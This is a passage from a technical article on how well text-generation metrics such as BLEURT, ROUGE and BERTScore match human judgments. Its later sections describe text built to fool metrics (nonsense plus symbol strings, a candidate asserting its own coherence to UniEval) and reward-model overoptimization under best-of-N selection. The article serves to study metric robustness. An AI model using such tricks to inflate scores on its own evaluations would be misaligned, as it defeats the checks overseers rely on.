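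A summary that fits within 512 tokens is still unusual input for BLEURT. Sellam and colleagues designed it to compare sentences, and Pu and colleagues fine-tuned the large RemBERT model in their paper with a limit of 128 tokens. The public BLEURT-20 has a longer limit and can accept a summary of several paragraphs, but it learned from ratings of translations.

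## How closely BLEURT matches human judges

BLEURT's best published results are for translation, the task its training ratings came from. Sellam and colleagues tested it on translations into English from the WMT shared tasks of 2017, 2018 and 2019, and for each test year they trained it only on ratings from earlier years. The table shows Kendall's tau between each metric's scores and the human ratings of individual translations, averaged over seven source languages.

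| Metric | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level BLEU | 0.324 | 0.228 | 0.227 |
| BERTScore with BERT-large | 0.533 | 0.310 | 0.300 |
| BERTScore with RoBERTa | 0.580 | 0.329 | 0.320 |
| BLEURT without the synthetic stage | 0.598 | 0.345 | 0.332 |
| BLEURT | 0.625 | 0.356 | 0.338 |

A tau of 0.625 means that BLEURT ordered about 81% of translation pairs the same way the raters did, compared with 79% for BERTScore with RoBERTa and 66% for BLEU. Most of the improvement over word matching therefore came with BERTScore, and BLEURT matched the raters on about two more pairs in every hundred.

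Ratings were noisier after 2017 and every metric scored lower, so scores in different columns are not comparable. BLEURT's lead over the better version of BERTScore also shrank, from 0.045 to 0.027 and then 0.018. The two metrics tied at 0.336 on WMT's official measure for 2019, a variant of tau that leaves out pairs with similar ratings.

The choice of language model explains part of the gap between BLEURT and BERTScore. BLEURT is built on BERT-large, and BERTScore with the same model trails it by 0.092 in 2017 and 0.038 in 2019. Switching BERTScore to RoBERTa closes about half of that gap in both years, without using any human ratings.

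The paper's other test used WebNLG, the dataset of short descriptions generated from database facts. It has human ratings of semantics, grammar and fluency for 4,677 pairs from nine systems. Sellam and colleagues varied the share of these ratings used for training, from none to about half, to see how many BLEURT needed to adapt to the new task.

A plain BERT, with neither the synthetic stage nor the translation ratings, needed about a third of the data to beat the older metrics and BERTScore on most comparisons. With the synthetic stage added, 836 rated pairs were enough to make it competitive. The full BLEURT roughly matched BERTScore without any WebNLG ratings, though BERTScore was using the weaker BERT-large.

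Sellam and colleagues did not train or test BLEURT on ratings of summaries. Translations and WebNLG descriptions are supposed to convey everything in the input, so a good candidate has the same content as a good reference. A summary omits most of the article, and two good summaries can omit different parts. Calling BLEURT a successor to ROUGE for summarisation therefore requires separate evidence, and that evidence is mixed.

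### Three tests on summaries

Fabbri and colleagues did not include BLEURT in SummEval, but a team from Munich and Utrecht later ran it on the same summaries for *References Matter* (2025). They applied BLEURT-20, without further training, to summaries from the 16 systems that have expert ratings, and varied the number of references from 1 to 11. With one reference, BLEURT typically agreed with the experts less than ROUGE did on individual summaries, but it overtook ROUGE and the other word-matching metrics when given more references.

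BERTScore did best on coherence, fluency and relevance, while METEOR and a version of ROUGE that averages over references did best on consistency. All the correlations on individual summaries were weak.

Shen and Wan (2023) found the opposite order in *OpinSummEval*, using a single reference. They studied opinion summarisation, which condenses several customer reviews into one short text. Two annotators rated the output of 14 systems on 100 sets of eight Yelp reviews. Each cell below gives the system-level tau, then the summary-level tau.

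| Quality rated | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore F1 | BLEURT | BARTScore, given the reviews | GPT-3.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of topics | -0.12 / 0.11 | 0.10 / 0.14 | 0.19 / 0.16 | 0.38 / 0.21 | 0.65 / 0.22 | 0.56 / 0.30 |
| Self-coherence | -0.23 / 0.09 | 0.03 / 0.15 | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.36 / 0.22 | 0.76 / 0.29 | 0.62 / 0.25 |
| Sentiment consistency | -0.29 / 0.00 | -0.07 / 0.05 | 0.00 / 0.06 | 0.29 / 0.16 | 0.77 / 0.34 | 0.56 / 0.33 |
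| Readability | -0.02 / 0.06 | 0.11 / 0.10 | 0.38 / 0.30 | 0.53 / 0.30 | 0.46 / 0.33 | 0.62 / 0.42 |

BLEURT correlates better with human judges than ROUGE does on every dimension at both levels, and at system level it also beats BERTScore. But with just 14 systems, only one of BLEURT's four system-level correlations, the one for readability, is statistically significant.

*SummScore* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports the highest figures for BLEURT on SummEval, with Pearson correlations of 0.46 for coherence, 0.32 for consistency, 0.46 for fluency and 0.56 for relevance, against 0.18, 0.22, 0.17 and 0.33 for ROUGE-1. But Lin, Li and colleagues first fine-tuned BLEURT on 1,000 of SummEval's 1,600 rated summaries, then tested it on the other 600. Their results show what BLEURT can learn from summary ratings, so they don't contradict the poor single-reference result for BLEURT without this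 fine-tuning.

These figures are probably also too high, because SummEval has 16 summaries of each article and a random split puts almost every test article into the training data as well. The same experiment casts doubt on how much BLEURT's earlier training helps with summaries. An ordinary BERT that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned in the same way reached 0.55, 0.37, 0.46 and 0.56, matching or beating BLEURT on every dimension, allowing for rounding.

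### Why the results disagree

Much of the conflict between SummEval and OpinSummEval arises because ROUGE does far worse on Yelp reviews than on news. A Yelp summariser has to choose among opinions that often contradict each other, and its summary can share many words with the reference while getting the opinions wrong. GPT-3.5 received the highest human ratings on all four dimensions but came 12th of 14 on ROUGE-1. RecurSum came third on ROUGE-1 but second to last with the annotators on three of the four dimensions. (Some of these ROUGE scores come from the systems' own papers.) Word overlap is a better guide on news, where copying keeps most facts right. BLEURT beat ROUGE on Yelp, but its correlations with human ratings were only modest.

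The number of references matters because people summarise the same article differently. *References Matter* scored each human-written SummEval summary against the others for the same article. The best and worst human summaries of an article differed by about 35 ROUGE-1 points on average, while the range across all the systems' summaries was under 20. A single reference is therefore a poor stand-in for the full set of acceptable summaries. BLEURT compares a candidate with one reference at a time, and the paper used the highest score, so each added reference gave a good summary another chance to match.

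Metrics work under harder conditions in ordinary use on CNN/DailyMail than in this test. The team averaged its single-reference results over 11 references, ten of which crowd workers had written for the purpose. Most researchers have only the eleventh, the highlights that the news site published with the article. One set of highlights, about the footballer Radamel Falcao, ends by inviting the reader to click for more Manchester United news. Experts in a study by Fabbri and colleagues gave it 2.0 out of 5 for consistency and 2.3 for relevance.

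BLEURT does rank systems clearly more consistently than ROUGE when the reference changes. The team picked one reference per article at random, ranked 20 systems (the original 16 and four large language models), and repeated this 100 times. The average tau between two rankings was 0.86 for BLEURT, 0.79 for BERTScore and 0.51 for ROUGE-1. The lowest tau was 0.67 for BLEURT and slightly below zero for ROUGE-1.

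ROUGE-1 did better than BLEURT on DUC2004, a news dataset with summaries of at most 75 characters, reaching 0.99 to BLEURT's 0.88. A stable metric is also not necessarily accurate, since one that just counted the candidate's words would produce the same ranking every time.

BLEURT's results also depend on which quality people rate. On Yelp it does best on readability, which fits its training on WMT ratings, since those correlate closely with fluency. It does worst on sentiment consistency, for which annotators must compare the summary with the reviews. BLEURT never receives the reviews. BARTScore, when given them, reaches 0.77 at system level on the same dimension. Lin and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained two versions of their metric, SummScore. The version that compared the summary with the article had a correlation of 0.49 with the consistency ratings, and the one that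 compared it with the reference had 0.43.

The instructions given to raters can reverse how well a metric appears to agree with them. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) had people rate the same news summaries under different instructions. When raters compared each summary with the reference, ROUGE-1's system-level tau was 0.84. When raters judged how well each summary covered the article, without seeing the reference, it was -0.21.

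BLEURT was not among the metrics tested, but the finding is relevant to it. Most of the WMT raters whose scores BLEURT was trained on compared a translation with a reference, whereas SummEval's experts rated summaries against the source article. BLEURT may therefore have learned to predict a different judgment from the one SummEval records.

Human ratings of a summary against its article have faults too. In the same study, these ratings correlated at 0.93 with ratings from people who never saw the article, and at 0.88 with summary length. Raters seem to have relied largely on a general preference for longer summaries, so a metric whose scores differ from theirs may still be accurate.

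On Yelp, BLEURT agrees with human judges on relevance more closely when it compares systems (tau = 0.38) than when it compares summaries of the same reviews (tau = 0.21). The second figure matters more to a developer who uses BLEURT to pick the best of several candidates.

### Why agreement falls as outputs improve

The systems in SummEval date from 2017 to 2019. *References Matter* tests the metrics on newer systems, using ratings by three master's students. They rated summaries by four large language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, of 48 documents in 12 genres. The scores from all the metrics matched the human ratings even less closely than on SummEval, and adding references no longer helped.

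Some of this decline is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a metric's score is the true quality plus an independent error, with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$. The correlation between score and quality is then

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

With $\sigma_q=1$ and $\sigma_e=0.75$, the correlation is 0.8. If the outputs improve until they are nearly equally good, so that $\sigma_q$ falls to 0.3, the correlation drops to 0.37 even though the metric's errors are no larger. The quality-drift experiment described earlier showed this effect in translation. Raters also make errors, which lower the correlation further when the outputs differ little in quality.

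Liu and colleagues measured the effect on 12 news summarisers. They broke each reference into single facts and had annotators check which facts each summary contained. They sorted the 66 pairs of systems into six groups by how far apart the two systems were. As in the earlier study by Deutsch and colleagues, ROUGE-1 was almost useless on the closest pairs, with a tau of 0.09. Its tau rose to 0.64 in the next group and 1.0 in the remaining four. BERTScore had a tau of -0.09 on the closest pairs.

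Metrics that use a reference treat it as the ideal, which makes sense only while the reference is better than the candidates. The formula doesn't account for this problem either. The students rated Claude's summaries 4.75 for coherence and 4.26 for relevance on average, compared with 4.54 and 4.22 for the human-written ones. In Liu and colleagues' study, raters who judged summaries against the article gave GPT-3 an average of 3.76 and the published references 2.94. A summary that improves on the reference has to differ from it, and ROUGE, BERTScore and BLEURT all tend to score it lower for that difference.

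### BLEURT's successors

BLEURT-20 was still among the leading translation metrics in 2022. Freitag and colleagues, who ran that year's Metrics Shared Task, ranked it fourth, behind MetricX, COMET-22 and UniTE, and well ahead of BERTScore and BLEU. Researchers have since moved on to larger models. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes the newest generation of MetricX, which is also a Google metric. The team built it on Gemma 3, an open multilingual language model, and fine-tuned it on public WMT data. COMET's developers have likewise moved on to xCOMET, which marks the errors in a translation as well as scoring it.

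In 2025, WMT merged its competition for metrics with the one for reference-free quality estimation. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report that large language models did well at ranking whole translation systems, but that baseline metrics that use a reference outperformed them on individual segments.

The WMT (2026) task kept the merged format and focused mainly on judging translations in context, which BLEURT does not use. The task's findings, cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, are subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". A developer may therefore not need one of the largest models to judge translations well.

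The more direct remedy for summaries is to train on ratings of summaries. SummScore did this with a few ratings. In 2023, Clark and colleagues, who included BLEURT's three original developers, released SEAHORSE, a dataset of about 96,000 rated summaries in six languages. Raters answered six questions about each summary, such as whether the article supports everything in it. Clark and colleagues then trained metrics on these answers. The metrics take the article and the summary as input and need no reference, which avoids two of BLEURT's weaknesses on this task.

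A language model used as a judge needs instructions but no ratings. On Yelp, GPT-3.5 agreed with the annotators better than BLEURT did on every dimension, at both levels. Liu and colleagues found weaker results for a GPT-4 judge on news summaries, where the standard was the share of the reference's facts that a summary contains. The judge ranked systems about as well as ROUGE-1 (0.78 against 0.79) but did much worse on individual summaries, with a tau of 0.27 against 0.47.

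That criterion favours ROUGE, because a summary that contains the reference's facts usually contains many of its words. Both judges were also 2023 models, far weaker than those available in 2026, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Agreement on optimised text

Even a metric that agrees very well with human judges can make rare, severe errors that hardly affect the correlation. Suppose a metric scores 1,000 translations and ranks the only gibberish one first. A developer who keeps only the top-scoring translation gets the gibberish. But it appears in only 999 of the 499,500 pairs of translations, so getting all 999 wrong instead of right lowers tau by 0.004, less than the gap between BLEURT and BERTScore in any of the three test years.

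WMT's organisers account for a milder version of this problem every year. Some competing translation systems use an automatic metric to choose their output, either through minimum Bayes risk decoding or by reranking candidates with quality estimation. The organisers warned that their automatic ranking of August 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), might favour those systems, and they left the official ranking to human judges.

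## Text built or altered to mislead a metric

Some researchers look for a metric's rare, severe errors by writing bad text that scores high. Others damage good text and check whether the score drops by a sensible amount. The BLEURT results below all come from damaged text and concern translation.

### Nonsense that outscores real summaries

Mu and Lim built a program to compete with real news summarisers on ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore while producing text that was clearly not a summary. Like an ordinary summariser, it received the article but not the reference summary.

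The ROUGE half of the attack relies on the fact that about three quarters of the words in a CNN/DailyMail reference also occur in the article. Mu and Lim trained a small language model to predict whether each word of the article appears in the reference zero, one or two times. A short program then builds a text from the predicted words. It copies the longest unbroken stretch of the article that consists only of predicted words, crosses those words off the list, and repeats this until only stretches of one or two words remain.

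For an article about the cricketer Kevin Pietersen, the result starts with an almost complete sentence and then breaks down into fragments such as "Pietersen scored 170 for Surrey in The". It scored 56.84 on ROUGE-1, higher than the 55.45 that SimCLS, the strongest real summariser in the comparison, got for a readable summary of the same article.

The table gives averages over the whole test set. Both nonsense versions also contain a string of symbols aimed at BERTScore.

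| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 44.16 | 21.28 | 40.90 | 40.5 | 88.62 |
| SimCLS | 46.67 | 22.15 | 43.54 | 40.5 | 88.85 |
| Nonsense, stretches of three words or more | 46.71 | 20.39 | 43.56 | 39.6 | 87.80 |
| Nonsense, stretches of two words or more | 48.18 | 19.84 | 45.35 | 40.6 | 87.80 |

The version with two-word stretches scores 1.5 points higher than SimCLS on ROUGE-1, three times the average improvement that Deutsch and colleagues found in papers on this dataset. Both versions score lower than SimCLS on ROUGE-2, because each join between fragments creates a word pair that the reference is unlikely to contain. Allowing shorter fragments adds matching words but also more joins, so ROUGE-1 goes up and ROUGE-2 goes down.

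A better predictor could push ROUGE-1 much higher. A candidate made of exactly the reference words that appear in the article would have a precision of 1 and a recall of about 0.75, which gives a ROUGE-1 of about 86.

In ROUGE's defence, the nonsense does contain many of the right words, because a model trained on 287,226 articles and their references chose them. Mu and Lim point out that researchers first used ROUGE to judge summaries made of whole sentences copied from the source. Those sentences were nearly always fluent, so a metric only had to measure whether the summariser had picked the right ones. Researchers kept using ROUGE after summarisers began writing their own sentences, which were not guaranteed to be fluent.

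No such defence is available for BERTScore. Mu and Lim found that a single full stop scores about 0.892 on average against ordinary sentences, higher than any real summariser in their comparison. They don't explain why, but the result is easier to understand given how closely BERTScore's values are crowded together. The real summarisers all scored between 0.864 and 0.889, so a tiny advantage was enough to beat them. Rescaling doesn't help, because with a baseline of 0.83 the full stop still scores about 0.36 and SimCLS about 0.34.

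A lone full stop scores 0 on ROUGE, so Mu and Lim needed a string that would score well on both metrics. They searched for one made only of punctuation and other symbols, using a *genetic algorithm*, which keeps a small population of strings and repeatedly combines and randomly alters the best-scoring ones. After fitting a string to one reference, they found the reference on which it scored worst, fitted it to that one, and repeated the process. Fitting to fewer than ten references was usually enough to produce a string that scored well against almost any sentence.

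Mu and Lim then put more than 512 tokens of symbols in front of the broken sentences. BERTScore's software cuts off long text, so it scores only the symbols. ROUGE ignores symbols, so its score depends only on the broken sentences. When they averaged each system's rank on ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore, this text came second, behind SimCLS and ahead of BART.

They acknowledge that ROUGE's weaknesses were already known, citing earlier work in which scores rose simply because summaries got longer. Their contribution is a working system that scored well on three metrics at once. They accept that a simple filter for symbols would stop the part aimed at BERTScore, but reply that even the crudest attack worked on metrics in daily use. They leave BLEURT to future work.

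### Errors planted in good text

A much simpler way to damage a text is to shuffle its words. *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization* (2026) did this to machine-written summaries and found that shuffling did not change their ROUGE-1 scores. This is because ROUGE-1 counts single words regardless of their order.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran a much wider range of such tests in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*. They took one human-written translation or summary as the candidate and another as the reference, then introduced one type of error into the candidate. A metric failed if the damaged candidates did not score worse on average than the originals. For many errors, they also increased the damage in steps and expected the score to fall at each step.

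Cutting off the end of a news summary did not reliably lower its BERTScore F1, ROUGE-2 or ROUGE-L. He and colleagues found that the cuts lowered BERTScore's recall but raised its precision. Different summaries of the same article are probably most alike at the start, so cutting the end removes the words least likely to match. Submitting the whole article as its own summary raised BERTScore's recall from 0.266 to 0.332, but lowered F1 from 0.223 to 0.065 because so little of the article matched the reference.

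UniEval is a learned metric that asks a language model yes-or-no questions about a summary, such as whether it is coherent. It failed when He and colleagues submitted a candidate that contained no news, only an assurance that yes, the summary was coherent, consistent and relevant. This candidate scored 0.905, higher than the 0.864 for human-written summaries. A version that denied all three qualities still scored 0.813, compared with 0.563 for a real summary of the wrong article. ROUGE-L gave the assurance only 0.126, well below the 0.286 it gave the human summaries.

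He and colleagues tested BLEURT only on translation, and it does not appear in their list of blind spots. In their repetition test, they added copies of a translation's last four tokens to its end. BLEURT's result on this test is less reassuring than its absence from the list suggests.

| Metric | Original | 10 copies | 20 copies | 30 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 0.716 | 0.666 | 0.683 | 0.689 |
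| BARTScore, tuned on news summaries | -2.168 | -1.889 | -1.721 | -1.652 |

BLEURT passes because it scores all three damaged versions below the original, whereas BARTScore scores them above it. But BLEURT's score rises again as the repetition gets worse, and thirty copies of the same phrase lower a translation's score by less than 4%. This would fail the standard that He and colleagues applied to graded damage elsewhere. BLEURT's training may partly explain the failure, since its synthetic pairs probably contained few repetitions of this kind.

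Passing every one of these tests is also less impressive than it sounds, because BLEU passed all the translation tests too. A good translation shares many words with the reference, and most kinds of damage remove some of them, so even a metric that only counts matching words will detect the damage. The tests do not measure whether a metric can recognise a good translation that shares few words with the reference.

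### A true paraphrase against a false copy

*MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) sets metrics that harder task. Each test has one reference and two candidates. One candidate paraphrases the reference, and the other repeats it almost exactly but contains an error. A metric passes if it scores the paraphrase higher. ROUGE-1 fails the council example, which works the same way.

A program planted twelve kinds of error. Nine affect meaning (for example, wrong names, numbers or pronouns, added or missing words, and negation), and three affect only fluency (shuffled words, typos, and verbs that do not agree with their subjects). The table shows how often each metric passed on translation data, where guessing would give 50%, and how well its scores correlate with human ratings of ordinary translations.

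| Metric | All errors | Meaning errors only | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 32.9% | 27.2% | 0.380 |
| ROUGE | 34.3% | 28.7% | 0.425 |
| BERTScore | 65.3% | 60.9% | 0.620 |
| COMET | 67.4% | 67.0% | 0.676 |
| BLEURT | 74.8% | 79.8% | 0.708 |
| BARTScore F1 | 78.4% | 77.8% | 0.593 |
| Entailment classifier (NLI-R) | 85.0% | 92.1% | 0.451 |

This is the clearest direct comparison between BLEURT and ROUGE on misleading text, and BLEURT leads by about 40 points. Some of that gap exists because Chen and Eger chose candidates that would defeat a word-counting metric. BLEURT's lead over BERTScore is more informative. Training on human ratings can't fully explain that lead, because BARTScore uses no ratings and does about as well as BLEURT. COMET's figures come from only two of the datasets, so they are not strictly comparable with the rest.

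BLEURT still rated the false copy at least as high as the true paraphrase in about one in five tests of meaning. In one case, the reference said that Freedom House, which rates countries' political freedom, had downgraded Mali. A candidate that replaced Mali with "Melissa" scored 0.834, while a correct paraphrase scored 0.787. In another, the reference said that indoor air pollution killed 1.3 million people a year. BLEURT gave 0.767 to a candidate that put the figure at 6.9 million and 0.682 to one that spelled out the correct number.

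These examples are typical. Most of the metrics were poor at detecting wrong names, numbers and pronouns, while BLEURT and COMET were good at detecting omissions, additions and shuffled words. The program picked its wrong names and numbers at random, so someone who could try many wrong words and keep the highest-scoring one would mislead BLEURT at least as often, and probably more often.

The entailment classifier, a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, was the hardest metric to mislead, but its scores agree poorly with human judgments of ordinary translations. It responds mainly to logical conflict and performs near chance on the fluency errors. A metric can therefore be robust against false statements and still measure quality poorly. Among the other metrics, those that were harder to mislead also tended to agree better with human judgments, with a rank correlation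 of 0.60.

Around the same time, Karpinska and colleagues published a study in which recent metrics mostly reached more than 95% accuracy. Chen and Eger attribute the difference to the choice of candidates. Karpinska and colleagues compared a translation with a damaged version of itself, much as He and colleagues did, so they never tested a faithful text with unfamiliar wording against a false one with familiar wording.

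On summaries, ROUGE passed 18.5% of the tests, compared with 59.8% for BERTScore and 86.4% for the entailment classifier. Chen and Eger did not run BLEURT on summaries. The metrics they did run ranked in a similar order on translation, so BLEURT would plausibly beat ROUGE on summaries too.

### Searches that push a score down

The errors so far came from fixed recipes. Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, instead let search programs look for edits that would hurt a particular metric. They started from 19,000 German-to-English outputs of systems from 2012, 2017 and 2022, and attacked BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET with four methods:

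- CLARE replaces, inserts or merges words with the help of a model that fills in blanks.
- The Faster Genetic Algorithm substitutes words.
- Input Reduction deletes words.
- DeepWordBug swaps, changes, deletes or inserts single characters.

An edited translation qualified if it lowered the metric's score by more than one standard deviation without becoming much less fluent. Huang and Baldwin measured fluency by *perplexity*, which is higher when a language model gives the text's words lower probabilities. They searched for edits that changed the translation as little as possible.

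CLARE found a qualifying edit for about 99% of the sentences when it attacked BLEURT or BERTScore, but for only about 20% when it attacked COMET. Deleting words succeeded just over 50% of the time on COMET and between 31% and 34% of the time on BLEURT. Character edits rarely worked on any of the three.

These success rates do not by themselves show a fault in the metrics, because replacing one word can ruin a translation and make a lower score correct. Huang and Baldwin therefore had people rate how well 2,800 edited translations and their originals preserved the reference's meaning. Across three metrics, three years and four search methods, the metric's score fell by significantly more than the human rating in 25 of the 36 combinations.

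The damage was worst on the 2022 translations, which were the best before editing. Edits by CLARE and the genetic algorithm lowered BLEURT's correlation with human ratings by more than 0.2, and COMET's by more than 0.4. These two methods had more trouble lowering COMET's scores, but when they succeeded, its correlation fell further. Huang and Baldwin suggest that both metrics were trained on ratings of older, worse translations and don't generalise well to good translations with one small flaw. This is consistent with Agrawal and colleagues' finding that BLEURT-20 is less accurate on high-quality translations.

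This is over-penalisation, not gaming. Every edit in the experiment lowers the score, so a developer who selects or trains for high scores would discard all of them. Huang and Baldwin describe over-penalisation as very different from overestimation. To test for gaming, the same search programs could instead keep edits that raise BLEURT's score, and people could then rate the results.

Their data offers at most a hint about what such a search would find. Small edits to a good translation can change BLEURT's score a lot, but they could lower it far more than they can raise it. If the original translation is already close to the reference, its score may have little room to rise.

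Metrics that check a summary's facts against its source are similarly unstable. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) cites earlier work in which reordering or simplifying a summary without changing its meaning caused large shifts in score. Its own tests showed the same problem, often worse, on long documents.

### Shortcuts in reference-free metrics

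A learned metric may score well on a standard dataset by responding to a simple feature that happens to accompany quality. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, looked for such features in metrics that use no reference. They call a feature a *spurious correlate* if it correlates with human scores on the available data but would not on a carefully constructed test.

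For summaries, the feature was *density*, the average length of copied passages, which had closely tracked expert consistency ratings in SummEval. Durmus and colleagues used the same ratings to examine FactCC and DAE, two metrics trained to detect statements that the article does not support. FactCC had a correlation of 0.36 with the human scores and 0.59 with density. DAE had a correlation of 0.38 with the human scores and 0.76 with density.

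They then checked how often each metric ranked a pair of summarisers the way people did.

| Metric | All pairs of systems | Faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |

On all pairs, the trained metrics do no better than measuring density, the length of copied passages. On systems that write mostly their own sentences and stay faithful to the article, all three do worse than chance. Those systems were the most advanced at the time, and developers most needed to compare them. Durmus and colleagues raised accuracy on these systems to 59.2% by training a metric to ignore density.

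The researchers found similar shortcuts in dialogue. On PersonaChat, which contains conversations between people playing assigned characters, the metric USL-H had a correlation of 0.496 with human ratings and 0.506 with response length. On another dataset, TopicalChat, a simple combination of length and perplexity agreed with human ratings better than any of the three learned metrics tested.

A correlation with density does not prove that a metric relies on it, because faithful summaries do tend to copy more. Durmus and colleagues did not try to raise any scores, but their results suggest that copying longer passages from the article could do so. BLEURT never receives the article, so the nearest equivalent is copying the reference's wording, and the Mali example shows that this can outweigh a serious error.

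The findings also complicate the case for entailment. FactCC and DAE are entailment models, yet their scores closely track how much text is copied. Chen and Eger found that their entailment classifiers depended less on shared words than other metrics did, but they mostly compared single sentences, which is what such classifiers are trained on. FactCC and DAE have to check a summary against a whole article. An entailment model that resists misleading sentences may therefore still be easy to mislead when it has to check a long document.

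### Tests of current metrics

BLEURT's successors were trained on more data and use larger underlying models. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) tested several of these successors on English-to-German, Chinese and Korean translation. It kept the candidates unchanged, corrupted the references in seven ways, and counted how often a candidate scored higher against the corrupted reference than against the clean one. Human judges preferred the clean version in 99.8% of comparisons.

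| Metric | Names swapped | Wrong language | Negation changed | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 98% | 0% | 6% | 15% |
| BERTScore | 95% | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| UniTE | 65% | 4% | 2% | 12% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 27% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| MetricX-24-XXL | 23% | 14% | 4% | 7% |

chrF is a fixed metric that counts shared runs of characters, and the bottom three are learned metrics. The two newest, xCOMET and MetricX, make the fewest errors overall, but names remain their worst category, as they were among the weak points of metrics in Chen and Eger's tests.

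The figures for swapped names call for caution. Replacing a correct name in the reference should reduce its overlap with a candidate that has the right name, yet chrF rose by 43 points on average, far more than a few names could account for. The altered references probably differed in other ways that brought them closer to the candidates. If so, this column partly measures sensitivity to wording, and the gap between the old and new metrics on names alone could be smaller.

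The wrong-language result is also open to interpretation. A multilingual model can detect that a Spanish reference and a German candidate have the same meaning, and a high score is then correct. Kim and colleagues count such a score as an error because they think a metric should disregard a reference in the wrong language.

These tests measure what a metric detects, not how far a developer could inflate its score, because a developer normally controls the candidate and not the reference. *Remedy-R* (2025) comes closer to measuring inflation. It introduces a metric in which a language model reasons about a translation before scoring it, and compares this metric with older ones on MSLC24, a collection of abnormal translations. COMET-22 and MetricX-24 sometimes gave high scores to nonsense or to text copied from the source. MetricX-24 did so even though its developers had trained it on synthetic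 examples of empty and invented translations.

Remedy-R scored empty translations near zero and sharply penalised copied text, without training on synthetic examples of either. Its developers chose the comparison, however, and a metric that handles these known kinds of bad text may still have weaknesses that only a search targeting that metric would find.

### Which faults are visible in advance

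Most of ROUGE's faults follow from its formula. For example, shuffling a text's words leaves its ROUGE-1 score unchanged, and strings of likely words score high. The failure on truncated summaries also depends on how people summarize the same article, so a developer would have to examine the data to predict it.

BERTScore's matching rule explains why one wrong word has little effect and why recall rewards copying the whole article, but it does not explain the full stop. He and colleagues also wrote a program that altered translations while keeping BERTScore high. Changing "seven" coworkers to "eight", or "he" to "they", could raise the score slightly. When they turned these changes into general rules and applied them to the whole dataset, the effect disappeared. The changes worked only in particular sentences, so a list of known weaknesses would not have helped anyone find the next one.

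Some of a learned metric's weaknesses can be predicted from its design. UniEval uses yes-or-no questions, so a candidate text that answers them might score higher. The reference-free version of COMET does not check which language a translation is in, and He et al. found that it scored untranslated source text above human translations (0.126 against 0.114). BLEURT's design implies that it cannot detect a false statement that also appears in the reference. But its architecture gives no reason to expect that thirty repetitions of a phrase score higher than ten.

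Finding bad text that BLEURT scores highly therefore requires a search, which is feasible. Mu and Lim's genetic algorithm kept 10 strings for up to 2,000 generations, which requires roughly 20,000 scores for each reference. BLEURT-20 could compute those scores in about 76 minutes on a graphics processor, based on Google's figure of 3.8 minutes per 1,000 pairs. Researchers who trained a translation model to raise BLEURT's score found such text, the "universal translations" described in the section on training.

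## Picking the candidate that scores highest

Best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N outputs, stress-tests a metric without access to the generator's internals. Its results are a better guide to ordinary use than results from nonsense text written to fool the metric.

### Why the winner is overrated

Suppose a generator writes several summaries of an article, all worth 70 points, and a scorer's random error adds or subtracts 5 points with equal chance. A single summary scores 70 on average, which is correct. With two summaries, there is a three-in-four chance that at least one gets the extra 5 points, so the higher score averages 72.5. With ten, the top score averages almost 75, although the quality is still 70. The average rises because picking the highest score favors summaries whose error was positive.

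When candidates differ in quality, part of the gain is genuine, as in the earlier calculation with correlations. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the same result in terms of the variances of quality and error, $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. If both are normally distributed and independent, and the average error is zero, a candidate that scores $s$ points above average has an expected quality above average by

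$$s\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

If true quality and the scorer's error both have a standard deviation of 1 point, half of any lead in score is real on average. The best of 4 candidates scores about 1.46 points above average and is 0.73 points better. The best of 16 scores 2.50 points above average and is 1.25 points better. Going from 4 candidates to 16 raises the error in the winning score from 0.73 to 1.25 points, but it also improves the chosen text.

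Random error of this kind never makes extra candidates harmful. Quality falls only if the scorer's errors get worse among the highest-scoring texts. Gao and colleagues give the example of a scorer trained on data in which longer answers were always better. Selecting for length helps at first, but stronger selection eventually favors answers longer than any in the training data, and the extra length no longer improves them.

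### How far selection can move a generator

Researchers measure selection pressure with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which shows how far the distribution of chosen texts has moved from the generator's original distribution. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the chosen texts, in nats if the logarithm is natural.

For best-of-N the divergence has a simple formula. Let $u$ be the share of the generator's outputs that score no higher than a given text. For a single random output, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of N it has density $Nu^{N-1}$, which piles up near 1. If no two outputs are identical or tied, the divergence is

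$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\!\left(Nu^{N-1}\right)du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

This gives about 2.0 nats for 20 candidates and 6.6 nats for 2,048. Each doubling of N adds only about 0.7 nats, so applying strong pressure soon takes a lot of compute.

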